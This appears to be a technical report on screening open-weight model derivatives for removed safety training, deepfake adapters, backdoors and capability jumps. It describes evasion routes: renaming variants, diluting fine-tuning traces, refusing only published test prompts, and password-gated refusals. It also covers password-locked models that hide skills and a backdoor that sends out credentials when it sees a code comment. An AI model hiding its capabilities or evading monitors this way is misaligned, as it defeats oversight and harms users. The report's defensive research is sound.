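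10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classified a quarter of them (411) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The documentation mentions Ollama, a separate model registry, in 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. Someone who monitors only Hugging Face may therefore miss the copy that an application runs.

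Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure precision or recall. 10a Labs also counted repositories, some of which may hold the same weights. The search relied on names, descriptions and known producers, which is a larger problem for finding hidden variants. It would miss a variant uploaded from a new account with a neutral name and description.

### Do labelled variants behave as advertised?

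A label shows what an uploader claims, so someone has to run the model to find out whether it answers harmful requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, did this for a small sample. A keyword search of Hugging Face found 8,608 repositories, though some of the search terms, such as "roleplay", don't necessarily mean that a model's refusals have been removed. Sokhansanj then sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. These figures replace the preprint's 74.1% and 18.8%, which 10a Labs still quotes.

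The sample covered the main model families and favoured large, recent models. It wasn't random, so 80% is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. The unmodified models also differed widely in how often they complied. One, which DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into a Qwen model, complied with 39% of the requests although nobody had deliberately removed its safety training. A monitor who flagged every model above, say, 30% would have flagged this one too.

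The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of requests. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared several language models' judgments with those labels. On whether a reply was compliant, GPT-5 matched the labels in 99.7% of cases, but Llama 3.3 70B matched them in only 68.3%. A monitor who used the weaker judge could easily mistake its errors for differences between the models being compared.

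### Extending labels along declared lineage

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to identify uncensored models by using information about related models. One model's card didn't describe its safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content, which suggested the model was uncensored. In a later test, it answered 51 of 55 harmful requests.

Their system, UFinder, applies this reasoning to a graph of 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets. The links come from model cards and show which models and datasets each one was made from. Each node v starts with a list of numbers hᵥ that summarises its description and declared origins. A neural network then combines the lists of neighbouring nodes:

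h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ,

where u runs over the neighbours of v, W is a learned matrix, and αᵥᵤ is the learned importance of neighbour u. A classifier uses the result to label the node. Lin and colleagues trained the system on 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with safety training and 171 labelled datasets. It classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

In cross-validation, UFinder was 98.9% accurate on models, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching and 85.4% for a language model that read the same metadata. But the labels came from descriptions and tags too, so the test mainly measures agreement with what people had written. The examples with safety training came from official organisations, so the network may have learned partly to distinguish official releases from community uploads. That would raise its score without making it better at finding models whose safety training has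 been removed.

Lin and colleagues tested 106 models on 55 harmful requests. Models classified as uncensored answered 69.3% of the requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for the others. But the uncensored label also covers models that were released without safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model and the most downloaded on the list. The figure of 11,598 is therefore not a count of variants whose safety training was removed.

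The graph also adds less coverage than its size suggests, because 15,732 of the models came from searches for terms such as "uncensored". Inferring missing links from model weights could extend it to models with no useful model card, so that an unlabelled child of a known uncensored model would be linked to its parent. But if someone removes the safety training from a well-behaved model and gives the result a neutral name, all its neighbours will look safe, and the graph would probably classify it as safe too.

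### Deepfake variants of image models

Many harmful variants of image models add an ability instead of removing a refusal. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people. Most were small adapters on Civitai, a platform for image models, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 deepfake variants analyzed in detail, 96% targeted women.

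The evidence again came from tags, names and descriptions. Civitai's "Celebrity" tag supplied most of the total, and the researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 popular variants of two image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They sensibly generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the study measured the variants' advertised purpose rather than their output.

Labels may become less informative once a platform acts on them. In May 2025, the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, noted that Civitai had committed to removing deepfakes of identifiable people. Uploaders who want to avoid removal now have a reason to leave the person's name out of the label. A later count based on labels could therefore fall even if the number of deepfake adapters did not.

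| Survey | How it found candidates | What it counted | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | keywords and known producers | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | none |
| Sokhansanj | keywords | 8,608 repositories | 20 modified and 5 unmodified models |
| Lin and colleagues | mostly keywords, then declared lineage | 11,598 models, including some that never had safety training | 106 models |
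| Hawkins and colleagues | tags, names and descriptions | almost 35,000 deepfake variants | none |

### Recognising renamed copies

Comparing weights could help with the thousands of repackaged copies, because a new name doesn't change the numbers in the file. Let W be the parent's weights, Δ the change that produced a known variant, and X the weights of an unlabelled upload. A monitor can calculate

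s = (X − W)·Δ / ‖Δ‖²,

which is 1 if X is the known variant and 0 if X is the unmodified parent.

Quantisation adds a rounding error ε to the weights. If the errors are unrelated to Δ, they typically shift the score by about ‖ε‖ / (‖Δ‖√n), where n is the number of weights. Even if ε is ten times as large as Δ, the shift over 25 million weights is only 0.002. A quantised copy of the variant should still score close to 1, and a quantised copy of its harmless parent close to 0, although both have almost the same cosine similarity to the parent.

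This calculation still needs to be tested on real files, and it would fail if someone reordered the hidden units. It also requires a catalogue of known variants. The surveys could supply one, but it would not include newly made variants.

### Does position on a map help?

Distance on a behavioural map is a poor sign of what changed in a model. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten harmless maths examples, its LLM DNA moved almost as far (0.69) as it did with 10,000 (0.80). If a safety-removed variant was 0.7 from its parent, a monitor could not use distance to tell it from a model fine-tuned on ten maths examples.

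Wu and colleagues didn't measure any variants whose safety training had been removed, so nobody knows how far removing it would move a model. If the removal affected only refusals, the model's answers to their general-knowledge questions might barely change.

There is evidence that removing refusals also changes other behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with modified versions in which a single producer had removed refusals from both. Each of the four models predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, making each prediction five times. None of them refused any of the 21,600 requests, so any difference between an original model and its modified version was a side effect.

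| Change after refusal removal | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

Answers to harmless questions can show that someone has altered a model, but they may not show how. Both models with refusals removed became more optimistic, but stated confidence rose in one and fell in the other. The experiment included no ordinary fine-tunes, and training on cheerful company reports might also raise optimism. Two model families and one producer are also too few to establish a general pattern for refusal removal.

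In Fafuła's discarded first run, the outdated chat template that came with the modified Gemma garbled its instructions. An earlier pilot, also discarded, had used copies quantised by different tools, and its main finding did not hold in a cleaner comparison. On a map, either fault could look like a change in the weights, so a monitor comparing parent and child should check that both models receive exactly the same text and run at the same precision.

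A more direct solution would be to build a log-likelihood map from harmful requests paired with refusals, as suggested earlier. A monitor could then look at the probability each model assigns to the refusals instead of the total distance.

### Reading the subject of a change

Instead of choosing questions in advance, an examiner can look for traces of the fine-tuning data in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with their parents on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

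δ = average of (h_child − h_parent),

where h is the activation at a middle layer.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the differences for three texts are (2.1, 0.4), (1.8, −0.5) and (2.1, 0.1). Their average is (2.0, 0.0). The changes in the second coordinate depend on the text and cancel out. The first coordinate rises by about 2 for every text, which suggests that fine-tuning has added a constant bias.

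To interpret the bias, the researchers translated δ into related words. They also added a multiple of δ to the child's activations as it generated text, which pushed its replies towards the subject of the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, δ translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it made the model answer an unrelated request with baking instructions. GPT-5 then read these results, sent up to five prompts to both models, and described what the child appeared to have learned.

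With this information, GPT-5 identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% when it could only question the models, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% by questioning alone. One test model had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. Its activations revealed this preference, which nobody could have found by reading the data.

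The method can also work without the exact parent model. Minder and colleagues compared several fine-tuned chat models with the original base model instead of the chat model each was fine-tuned from. The difference included all the ordinary chat training, but GPT-5 did about as well. A monitor who has identified the right family but the wrong generation might therefore still get a useful answer.

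For safety monitoring, the main limitation is that all 33 models had narrow training data. Most had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, and none had only had its refusals removed. The activation results alone revealed bad data or abnormal behaviour for only three of the six harmful-advice models. Broad training similar to chat tuning left little or no trace. The experiments also measured whether GPT-5 could name the subject a model was trained on, so they provide no false-positive rate for an alarm meant to separate dangerous changes from harmless ones.

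Hiding the trace appears easy. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. Much smaller amounts also weakened the trace. In some models, mixing in web text also weakened what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, but an uploader might accept that.

The refusal-direction fingerprints described earlier measure refusal more directly, but pruning can change them as much as removing safety training does, so they also need a behavioural check.

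### Backdoored adapters

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word, which ordinary test questions are unlikely to include. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's replies, but it depends on the examiner choosing test prompts close to the unknown trigger. Examining the weights doesn't require guessing the trigger. Adapters are especially convenient to examine this way because the file contains only the change Δ, so the examiner doesn't have to subtract the parent model's weights.

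Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor teaches a simple rule, which should concentrate the adapter's change in a few directions. They calculate the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the change, which give its strength in each direction, and convert them to shares πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ. Two of their measures are

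E = π₁ and H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ.

E is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, and the entropy H is high when the change is spread evenly across directions. An adapter with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1 has E = 0.70 and H = 0.94, while one with four singular values of 2.5 has E = 0.25 and H = 1.39. The first looks more like a backdoor because its change is mostly in one direction.

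The full detector combines these two measures with the largest singular value, the overall size of the change and the kurtosis of its entries. It takes all five measures from four attention matrices in one layer, and a simple classifier turns the 20 numbers into a score. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three base models, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier correctly classified 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters.

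The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but its false-positive rate could still be 5.8%, by the same calculation as for lineage tests. At that rate, a platform that screened 100,000 harmless adapters would flag 5,800 of them. The researchers also made all the test adapters themselves, with the same rank and in the same layer, while adapters on Hugging Face vary in both. They assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector.

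The signal may depend heavily on how a team makes its adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, statistics based on the size of the change an adapter makes perfectly separated harmless from backdoored adapters for a small Qwen model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest of the five measures, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61 when used alone. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma. Size also depends on ordinary choices such as the length of training, so a threshold from one collection might fail on another.

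Neither detector tests for the removal of safety training. An adapter that permanently removes it needs no trigger, and its changes may be spread over more directions than those of a backdoor that produces one fixed reply. A similar classifier might work if researchers trained it on both harmless adapters and ones that remove safety training, but success with backdoors doesn't show that it would.

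### A two-stage screen

These results suggest a screen that uses each kind of comparison for what it does best:

1. Find the upload's parent. For an openly labelled variant, the model card is often enough. Otherwise, a weight test can compare the upload with plausible bases of the same architecture.
2. Send the same harmful requests to the upload and to the original developer's release, and flag the upload if it answers many more of them.

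A variant should be compared with its most recent ancestor known to have its safety training intact. If someone takes a model whose safety training has been removed and fine-tunes it on poetry, the new model will refuse about as rarely as its immediate parent. The loss would show up in a comparison with the original release but not in one with the parent.

Comparing an upload with its parent model can distinguish a model whose safety training was removed from one that was always permissive, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. Knowing the parent also lets the monitor identify which developer to contact. Testing every upload against a fixed standard would be simpler, but it can't make this distinction. A monitor should still record the upload's own score, because a model that explains how to make a weapon is just as dangerous whether or not someone removed its safety training.

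The second stage needs few requests. If parent and child both answer 20% of harmful requests on average and each receives 50, the child's measured rate would be at least 30 points higher by chance in only about one comparison in 7,000. A child that answers 80% would almost always exceed that gap. Errors by the judge and differences between requests are likely to be bigger problems than sample size.

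Most of the time goes to downloading and starting the models. Lin and colleagues estimated that this takes ten minutes or more per model and considered it impractical to test the 700,000 language models they counted on Hugging Face. At ten minutes each, the same as for the log-likelihood map, 100 machines could cover the 44,000 most downloaded models in about three days. All 3.2 million models would take about seven months, before counting the time to answer any requests. A large platform could afford to check the 44,000 most downloaded models, and could check new uploads as they arrive.

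| Step | Largest relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting labelled variants | 17,727 repositories | precision and recall unknown |
| Finding parents | 455 models, by Qiu and colleagues | both true ancestors in the reported set 96% of the time, with 50 candidates |
| Testing harmful requests | 106 models, by Lin and colleagues | 69.3% answered by uncensored models, 23.1% by others |
| Reading the subject of a change | 33 models, by Minder and colleagues | broad subject correct for 91% |
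| Detecting backdoored adapters | 100 adapters for each of three bases | no errors |
| Both stages of the screen together | no published test found | unknown |

Only the collection of labelled variants has been done at the scale of a platform. Tests of methods for identifying a variant's parent model are large enough to justify a trial, but few include models that someone has deliberately disguised after removing their safety training.

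An uploader could also evade the second stage. They could train a model to refuse a published list of test requests while answering others, so the monitor should keep the requests secret and change them regularly. They could also add a backdoor that makes the model refuse everything until it receives a password. To address backdoors, the monitor would have to add a weight-based detector, which has the uncertain error rates described above.

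False alarms will come mainly from fine-tuning that wasn't meant to remove safety training. As Fafuła notes, earlier research found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. The hospital's medical model from the earlier example might answer more harmful requests than Qwen3.8-27B without anyone intending it. Flagging that model would be a correct warning to users, but a false alarm if the platform treats the flag as proof of intent. Nobody has measured how often ordinary derivatives would cross a given threshold. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% do, researchers would have to screen about 300 randomly chosen derivatives and get no alarms.

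## Can a map of models reveal a jump in capability?

Removing refusals changes which requests a model answers. Further training can also change what it is able to do, and a monitor would want to notice a large change early. The size of a capability jump is a residual:

J = measured score − predicted score.

Besides lineage, size and the recent trend, the prediction can use the computing power spent on training the model.

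For example, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it made by further training V3's base version, 25 days later. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale explained below. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point in 25 days, so R1's predicted score is 134.1. Its residual, the difference between its actual and predicted scores, is 5.6 points.

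Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two scores run from 128.6 to 135.6 for V3 and from 137.3 to 140.8 for R1, so the standard errors are about 2.1 and 1.1. If the errors are independent, the residual has a standard error of √(2.1² + 1.1²), or about 2.4. Chance alone would produce a residual above 3.9 points about one time in 20, so R1's jump is probably real.

R1 was a jump for its lineage and for open-weight models, but not for the field, so whether it was surprising depends on the forecast. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons at length before answering, had reached 142.7 a month earlier. Adding size to the prediction would not change it, because R1 has the same number of weights as V3.

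### How well a model's position predicts its scores

Three of the methods described earlier have also been used to predict benchmark scores, and they differ in how much they measure about the new model. The log-likelihood map uses the most information, since its coordinates come from the probabilities a model gives to 10,000 texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* describes a ridge regression on 996 models, which looks for the list of coefficients w that minimises

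Σ (fᵢ − qᵢ·w)² + α‖w‖²,

where fᵢ is model i's benchmark score and qᵢ its coordinates. The second term penalises large coefficients. Without it, the regression could fit the known scores perfectly and predict new ones badly, because there are ten times as many coordinates as models.

The researchers fitted the regression on four fifths of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. For the average of six benchmarks, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.976. The lowest correlation for a single benchmark was 0.935, on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

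If predicted and actual scores have a correlation of r, the typical prediction error is at least √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the actual scores. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.976 means a typical error of at least about 2.2 points. The researchers warn that some of the predicted models may have had close relatives among the models used for fitting, which would make prediction easier. They tested only models from one leaderboard, which stopped adding results in June 2024.

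Yax and colleagues set a harder test for PhyloLM, which compares models by the next tokens they choose. They held out one whole family at a time, so the regression was trained on no relatives of the models it predicted. The average correlation was 0.68, which would mean a typical error of 7.3 points if the spread of scores were the same. PhyloLM also uses less information per model, so holding out families may not explain the whole difference. Within single families the correlation averaged 0.64, so the method predicted differences within families as well as between them.

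In their atlas experiment, Horwitz and colleagues measured only the new model's place in the family tree. The average error for the Mistral family was 3.1 points on TruthfulQA.

Some models must have been much further from their relatives than most, though. The mean squared error was 23.5, which has a square root of 4.8 points. That figure would be 3.9 if the errors followed a bell curve with the same average size. Some of these exceptions may be mistakes in the data, because a small language model extracted the scores from model cards. Nobody can check the estimates for the roughly 17,200 models without a known score.

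| Method | What it measures about the new model | Could it use close relatives? | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood map | probabilities for 10,000 texts | yes | 0.976 |
| Model atlas | only its place in the family tree | yes | 0.885 |
| PhyloLM | 4,096 short queries | no | 0.68 on average |

### Why an exceptional derivative gets an ordinary prediction

Most derivatives are lightly changed copies of their parents, so their relatives' scores are a good guide to their own. But an average of neighbours' scores can never be higher than the best of those scores. The atlas also can't distinguish between siblings that have no children, because they are the same number of arrows from every other model. If 100 people fine-tune the same base model and one of the resulting models is far better than the rest, the atlas predicts nearly the same score for all 100.

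In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) looked for such exceptions by testing more than 2,000 derivatives from four families. They defined a hidden gem as a model outside the most downloaded 1% of its family that scores in the top 1% on a test and beats every popular model. They found at least one in every family on every test.

| Family | Maths: popular model | Maths: best gem | All tests: popular model | All tests: best gem |
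|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Some of the smaller gains could be luck. The full test had 2,500 questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 71% has a standard error of 0.9 points. The luckiest of 500 equally good models would score almost three points above its true accuracy, which is more than the overall gains for the two Qwen families. Luck can't plausibly explain the gains of 13 and 40 points in mathematics.

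In pictures of the family trees, the best models did not cluster near the root or along any obvious path. Over 90% of the gems had no documentation of the skill they excelled at, so a text search would not have found them either. This doesn't contradict the atlas experiment, because relatives can predict most scores well without showing which few models will be exceptional.

The log-likelihood map might do better, because training on mathematics changes the probabilities a model gives to mathematical text. But a correlation over 996 models is weak evidence that it does, since a few badly predicted exceptions would barely lower the correlation.

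Kahana and colleagues therefore search by direct testing, but spend few questions on weak models:

1. Every model in a family answers the same small set of questions. Using the same set means that no model gains from drawing easy ones.
2. Only the best 100 models continue, because most uploads are poor or broken and a few questions are enough to show it.
3. The survivors answer more questions, the weaker half drops out, and this repeats until one model remains.

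With an average of 50 questions per model, the search chose a model that ranked between second and fourth on average, depending on the family. At that rate, covering the 44,000 most downloaded models would take about 2.2 million answers, which a large platform could manage. A safety monitor would need to change the method to find every model above a dangerous level, not just the best one. Tests of dangerous skills can also take an AI agent hours per task, so 50 of them per model would take far longer than 50 school mathematics questions.

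### Placing many models on one scale

Comparing models from different families requires a common scale. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published an early method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Developers usually study scaling by training a series of ever larger models. Ruan and colleagues instead used the benchmark scores of about 100 existing models and found that a few numbers per model captured most of the differences. Within a family, each of these numbers S rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

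S ≈ a + b × log(compute).

The values of a and b differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. A monitor could use the formula's prediction to calculate the residual for a new base model. The formula is less useful for derivatives, because their makers rarely publish how much compute they used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, now provides a regularly updated scale. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's expected score is

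1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where k describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the results together, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared through models that took both. According to Globaia, which republishes the index, the scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences between scores have a meaning.

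The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the pace changed in April 2024, from 8 points a year to 15. Rates of 14 and 15 points a year give nearly the same forecast a few months ahead.

In November 2026 the best models rose above this trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, so the trend predicted about 168 for 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Epoch AI scored the new model at 174 in its brief of 11 November, nearly six points above the prediction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models lead the index, but that neither did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. A jump on a general index therefore doesn't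 show which practical tasks a model can now do.

### Where the best open-weight models stand

Both of the November leaders are closed. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. It equated this gap to a four-month delay.

At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures seem to disagree because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the delay grows to six months. The true gap may be larger still, because closed developers don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

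In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 when the record was 162.5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes it and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. For safety, the gap in particular skills matters more than the general gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3, was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

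These delays give a monitor some warning. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill, an open-weight model may have it within about half a year, and the monitor can prepare tests for it in the meantime. But the delay is an average, and the monitor can't use it to predict which developer or derivative will gain the skill first.

### How large a departure must be

A residual combines two errors. If the measured score has a standard error of s₁ and the prediction has one of s₂, an alarm should require

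J > z × √(s₁² + s₂²),

where z depends on how many false alarms the monitor can accept. For a single model chosen in advance, z = 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Kimi K3 is a borderline case by this standard. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.0 in April, and the trend adds 3.3 points over the 87 days between them, for a predicted score of 154.3. K3 scored 3.0 points above that, which is about equal to the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 was a clearer case at 5.6 points above its prediction, even though V3's score was less certain.

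Comparisons need to use scores from one edition of the index, because Epoch AI refits all the scores as it adds models and benchmarks. Between Epoch AI's May analysis and a later one, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and the score of Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6, but these shifts don't show that either model changed.

The index is much less precise for the small models that most derivatives come from. The 90% interval for Llama 3.1 8B runs from 104 to 121. A derivative with an equally wide interval would need to score about 12 points higher than its parent for the difference to be convincing. A shared set of questions, like the one Kahana and colleagues used, is a better way to compare closely related models.

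Screening many models raises the threshold further. To expect only one false alarm among 44,000 models, a monitor needs a z of about 4.1. With the atlas experiment's typical error of 4.8 points, it would flag only models that scored at least about 20 points above their prediction. It would miss even the best Llama derivative, which gained 13 points in mathematics, if mathematics scores were equally hard to predict. Large errors are also more common than a bell curve implies, so keeping false alarms this rare would require an even higher threshold.

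A lower threshold can work if the alarm only triggers more testing. At z = 2, the alarm would flag about 1,000 of the 44,000 models by chance, and the monitor could give the flagged models a second, longer test with new questions.

### False jumps

A model can score unusually well because its training data contained the test. The log-likelihood map includes a check for one kind of leakage. Its 10,000 texts come from the Pile, so models trained on the Pile assign them unusually high likelihoods. The researchers put each model's average log-likelihood and average benchmark score on a common scale and subtracted one from the other. Most of the models with the largest differences were known to have trained on the Pile.

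This check can detect whether a model was trained on the texts used to build the map, but not whether it was trained on the benchmark answers. A model that had memorised GSM8K would have a high benchmark score without an unusually high log-likelihood on the Pile, so the check would not flag it.

New questions are a better way to detect memorised answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K. Several model families did noticeably worse on them than on the originals, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both. Kahana and colleagues found their largest gains on GSM8K, so a monitor should repeat that comparison before treating such a gain as a new ability. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public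 benchmarks, which would explain the models' weaker results on private ones.

Test conditions can also cause a jump in scores. A model may score higher because an examiner let it reason for longer, gave it a calculator or wrote a better prompt. Examiners therefore need to test parent and child models with the same prompts, tools and limits.

Refusals can also distort scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, about 8% of tasks triggered safeguards that passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another evaluator might count refusals as failures. In that case, if an open-weight model refused 8% of a test's questions, a derivative that never refused could score up to eight points higher without being more capable. A monitor can avoid this error by scoring refusals separately from wrong answers.

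Distillation is different because the gain is real. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers can do much better than its size and base model predict. The capability isn't new to AI, since the stronger model already had it. But distillation may give a dangerous skill to a model that runs on a home computer, so a monitor should still treat the gain as a jump for the open-weight population.

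### Hidden jumps

Some models can do more than their test scores show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. An ordinary benchmark would have missed the hidden skill. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored it without the password.

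Such a model might appear on a map as a negative residual, with a measured score well below the one its coordinates predict. This would happen only if the hidden skill still affected the probabilities the model gives to ordinary text. Most negative residuals will have more ordinary causes, such as a faulty chat template or a bad conversion to another file format. A negative residual would therefore be a reason to check the setup first, and to try fine-tuning if the score remained low.

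Other abilities appear only after further training, even though no one has deliberately hidden them. Testing a base model's derivatives can provide evidence about these abilities that testing the base model can't. Hundreds of people have fine-tuned popular models in different ways, and their best result gives a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve. The popular version of Mistral 7B solved 40.6% of the mathematics problems, while one descendant solved 80.7%. Anyone who had judged the risk of releasing Mistral 7B from the first figure alone would have badly underestimated what others could make from it.

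This evidence is available only after a model is released, and only for skills that people choose to train and share. Someone who fine-tunes a model to design weapons, for example, has little reason to upload it.

### Has a map found a dangerous jump before direct testing?

None of the map or atlas experiments described here revealed a jump in capability. Researchers predicted scores for ordinary skills, such as common-sense reasoning, school mathematics and avoiding popular misconceptions, and checked the predictions against existing scores. Direct testing found the clearest jumps, including those by DeepSeek-R1, the hidden gems and the November models.

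A fair trial would fix the map and the alarm threshold, then apply them to models released afterwards. Researchers would test the flagged models and a random sample of the others for a dangerous skill, such as finding exploitable software flaws. The map would be useful if a much larger share of the flagged models had the skill. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence better supports spending a limited monitoring budget on a short direct test of every popular model and using its relatives' scores to judge whether the result is unusual.

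## Do models with a common ancestor share its flaws?

A model's relatives predict most of its test scores well. If they also share its flaws, monitors can use a record of lineage to decide which models to check first when someone finds a flaw in a base model. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 by continuing its pretraining, fine-tuning it briefly and then applying reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. If an examiner discovered that Kimi K2.5 leaked passwords in response to some cue, Cursor's customers would need to know whether Composer 2 did too.

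Experiments that planted flaws in a parent model suggest that the flaws usually weaken but survive in its child models. Much less evidence supports inferring that a child is safe because its parent passed a safety test.

### What the declared family trees show

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face and linked each model to the parent named in its tags. They found about 191,000 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, plus others for adapters, merges and quantised copies. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's release has 18 children, 13 of them quantised copies, and only two have children of their own. A search for models that name IBM's release as their parent would therefore miss 128 of its 146 descendants. Some lineages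 on the platform run to nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues also measured the "genetic similarity" between models. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, such as its licence, task and languages, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated the cosine similarity between models. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

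Models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to have metadata more like each other's than like the parent's. If fine-tuning changed metadata at random, parent and child would be more alike, because two siblings differ by both sets of changes. The children must therefore tend to change in the same direction. For example, a base model may list a dozen languages while most of its children list only English. A child's weights, however, are usually closer to its parent's than to its siblings'. The similarity in siblings' metadata reflects how people label their models, so it isn't evidence that siblings share safety flaws.

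The labels also lose information from one generation of models to the next. The licence changed on 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, usually from restrictive to permissive. For instance, Google's Gemma licence prohibits some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Derivatives that dropped it most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, these changes often violate the parent's licence.

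A derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A warning on the base model's card can therefore easily disappear within a generation or two.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen programming models and then trained them as an unsuspecting developer would. When a model working as a software agent read a certain comment in the code, the backdoor made it issue a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. The later training consisted of 3,000 updates on records of successful, harmless programming work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers then put the comment into 100 new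 situations and counted how often the model issued the command.

| Model size | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

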